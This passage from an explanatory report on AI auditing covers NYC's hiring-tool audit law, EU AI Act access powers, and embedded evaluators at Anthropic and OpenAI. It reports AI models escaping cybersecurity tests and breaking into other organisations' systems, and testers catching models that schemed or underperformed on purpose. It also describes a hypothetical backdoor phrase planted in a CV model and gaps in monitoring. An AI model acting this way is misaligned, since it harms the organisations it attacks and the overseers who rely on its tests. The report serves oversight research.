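Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many may well be right, since the department defines the covered tools narrowly and much recruiting software only schedules interviews or searches for candidates. Another employer said it used the kind of tool the law covers elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City. The law may therefore have reduced the use of hiring software, but nobody knows whether that reduced discrimination, because employers don't have to audit the human recruiters who replace it.

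Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. Because the law offers no protection from such suits, an employer with a bad audit may be safer breaking Local Law 144 than complying with it. Employers with good audits don't have this problem, so the law puts the least pressure on those with bad audits, whose compliance matters most.

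Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and that all audits go in one public repository. The broader coverage would include many employers whose recruiters barely look at the score. A milder alternative would be to require employers that use such software to declare why they think they are exempt. The EU AI Act similarly requires providers to register Annex III systems that they consider not to be high-risk. An employer's declaration could be false, but the city would at least know which employers to question.

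### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and whether companies had posted the results properly.

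Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed likely faults in public documents, but not how many employers were hiding a tool or an audit, which is the harder problem.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and the complaint system didn't work. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

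Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consulting firm that sells these bias audits, summarizes the city's response. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year.

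The department refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff identified. These refusals matter more than its promises, because better handling of complaints won't help applicants who can't know that a tool scored them. Limited resources are a fair reason not to inspect every employer, but the department could have started with the companies on the Comptroller's list.

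### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from the department, which has gained money and staff. Those resources must cover all the city's consumer and worker protection laws, so hiring software may get only a small share. More staff could inspect tools and question recruiters, but the law would still not cover an employer that gives a tool's score slightly less weight than the interview.

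The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study would be most useful if it counted the employers that use hiring software, including those that consider themselves exempt. Without that count, nobody can calculate what share of employers comply with Local Law 144.

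## Access for outside auditors and regulators

New York City's auditors calculate impact ratios from records that employers and vendors give them, and the law gives them no right to examine the software itself. Regulators and some private evaluators can examine much more. How much they find depends largely on the access they have, and the public may not learn all of it, depending on who controls the report.

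### What each level of access can reveal

Suppose the CV-ranking tool has four faults.

| Level of access | Fault it would catch | Why lesser access would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | The provider's only bias test included just 12 women | The provider's website says only that it "tested for bias" |
| Querying the system | Employment gaps lower the score | The provider never tested for this, so no document mentions it |
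| Seeing logs and training data | About once in 100,000 CVs, the tool misreads a date and gives a score of 0 | A tester who submits 1,000 CVs will probably never see it happen |
| Examining the weights | Someone edited the finished model so that a secret phrase in a CV produces a score of 95 | No tester would guess the phrase, nobody has used it yet, and the training data is clean |

The third row is a matter of arithmetic. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests show it at least once is

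**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a problem affects one CV in 100,000, a test of 1,000 CVs has about a 1% chance of including a case. The logs of a million real CVs should contain about ten cases, which an auditor could find by looking at every score of 0.

To catch the secret phrase, an examiner could compare the model in use with a copy saved at the end of training. Their weights would differ, but working out what the change does would be much harder than detecting it. The comparison would fail if someone had altered both copies.

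Even the lowest level of access can be useful. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, used non-public material to review part of an Anthropic risk report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of a staff survey, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

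Testers of language models can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this helped outside testers identify models that were scheming or deliberately underperforming, which the answers alone might not have revealed. Reasoning that shows no sign of either is weaker evidence, because models often leave out what influenced their answers.

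The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally. Others depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and auditors could not find a gap there by querying the model.

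### EU authorities and high-risk systems

Article 74 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to their documentation and to their training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it. An authority can also demand source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found other tests and checks insufficient.

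EU product law also lets these authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do so remotely. An inspector could pose as an employer, submit pairs of CVs with and without employment gaps, and detect any penalty for the gaps before the provider knew about the investigation. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for a technical test if the documents don't settle whether a system discriminates.

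Source code may be the wrong thing for regulators to demand. If a CV-screening tool penalises gaps in employment, its code would show how the program loads and runs the model, but the penalty is in the model's weights, which Article 74 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention. Annex VII expressly lets notified bodies ask for a trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, they assess only biometric systems. To get the CV tool's weights, a market surveillance authority would have to argue that its general powers over a product's software cover them.

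A complete file can also mislead. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection, warns that if the documents omit a change of model, an authority might order safeguards irrelevant to the current one. The chapter also notes that the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand any information they need and carry out audits. These powers matter because the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover hiring and lending until December 2027, and may never cover an older system whose design stays the same. A data protection authority could still examine the bank's old scoring model, because the model processes personal data.

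Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in enforcement to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. If an authority found that a hiring tool penalized applicants for employment gaps, it could order the provider to correct or withdraw the tool, and a fine could follow. The authority could announce its decision, but rejected applicants might never see the figures it was based on.

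### The AI Office and general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to use three powers over providers of general-purpose models.

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
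3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine.

The first major test may be close. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer that models had broken out of cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems. In October, the AI Office asked the companies for more information, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

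*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked real companies, but a provider could reply that it never meant to run a real-world test. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

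If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Office will have the least power over models that are still inside the company, and Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to arise there.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators can see that material and publish evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto what the evaluators publish.

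METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early result. It covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

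In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the factor had been 1.2, and only someone with access to the private version could tell the difference.

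### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations. The table takes their terms from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports |
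| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Free to set its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Goodfire's task is the clearest example of examining a model's internals, and it is also the one aimed least at the public.

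A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the pilot.

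Transluce will see a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. It can ask for more, and will publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, along with the rest of the unredacted report. If Transluce found an internal-only model behaving like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, the committee could act, but Transluce could not tell the public.

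OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that assessors need conversations with staff because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

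The pilots fall short of the promise, but they improve on the contracts OpenAI described in November 2025, which required outside testers to submit their publications for OpenAI's written approval.

### Access in the United States

The US government's access is much harder to assess. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests officials run, what result would worry them or what they would do about it.

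Despite that secrecy, the government can stop a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The public has no standard for judging whether the government was right to do so.

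On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate and regulate "independent verification organisations" with the expertise and methods to evaluate AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. AB 1405, signed the same day, requires the agency to create a register of AI auditors, who should be objective and independent of the companies they assess. Being on the register won't by itself give an auditor access to a company's systems. New York City has no comparable approval of auditors.

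The next table leaves out California because the agency still has to decide who qualifies.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | What they see | Who can publish or redact | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU authorities, high-risk systems | The state | Documents and data; source code as a last resort | The authority, within confidentiality rules | Correction, withdrawal or a fine |
| EU AI Office, general-purpose models | The Commission, which can appoint experts | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Required changes, restriction, withdrawal or a fine |
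| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment | Much of what employees see | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions | No automatic penalty |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff; Transluce takes no payment | A few models, their reasoning, selected tests and records | Transluce publishes, but nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | Full report to a board committee; no automatic penalty |
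| US pre-release access | The government; details not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Although the two schemes are voluntary, California's attorney general could sue a company under SB 53 if a finding published under either scheme showed that the company had broken its own published safety framework.

### Objections to outside access

Every additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Evaluators can reduce the danger by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, so that the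 most sensitive files never leave. They can also limit what their own colleagues know, as METR does by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and using codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026). These precautions make access slower and more expensive, but the delay and expense don't justify refusing it.

Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets. A competitor that learned how Anthropic speeds up its research could copy the methods. Confidential access mostly addresses this worry, since a regulator can act on a secret without publishing it. But the company usually knows best which details are valuable, so an evaluator may struggle to tell whether a redaction is necessary or merely suits the company. Apollo's rule against redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable helps only if somebody can settle disputes about it. Transluce can take such disputes to the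 board committee, which is at least separate from the managers who asked for the redaction.

An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has a reason to be lenient if it wants its contract renewed. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the group takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

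An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI company still depends on the company for access, without which it has nothing to evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence in May, which counts against the suggestion that it is soft on the company. The point about authority is much harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

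Few people can audit AI systems, and one organization, METR, is an assessor at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR's methods miss a type of problem, both companies' assessments may miss it. The European Commission can appoint experts with skills it lacks, but it may have to choose them from the same small group. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

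The field most lacks repeatable tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" companies is premature. Verma and colleagues define an audit as comparing a system with standards set beforehand, and nobody has written standards for this danger. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence, because researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgments they can't inspect. A financial regulator can keep a bank's records secret and still apply rules that everyone knows. METR had no such rules, so it had to judge for itself what Anthropic's figures meant, and the redactions removed most of the material that other researchers would need to dispute its judgment.
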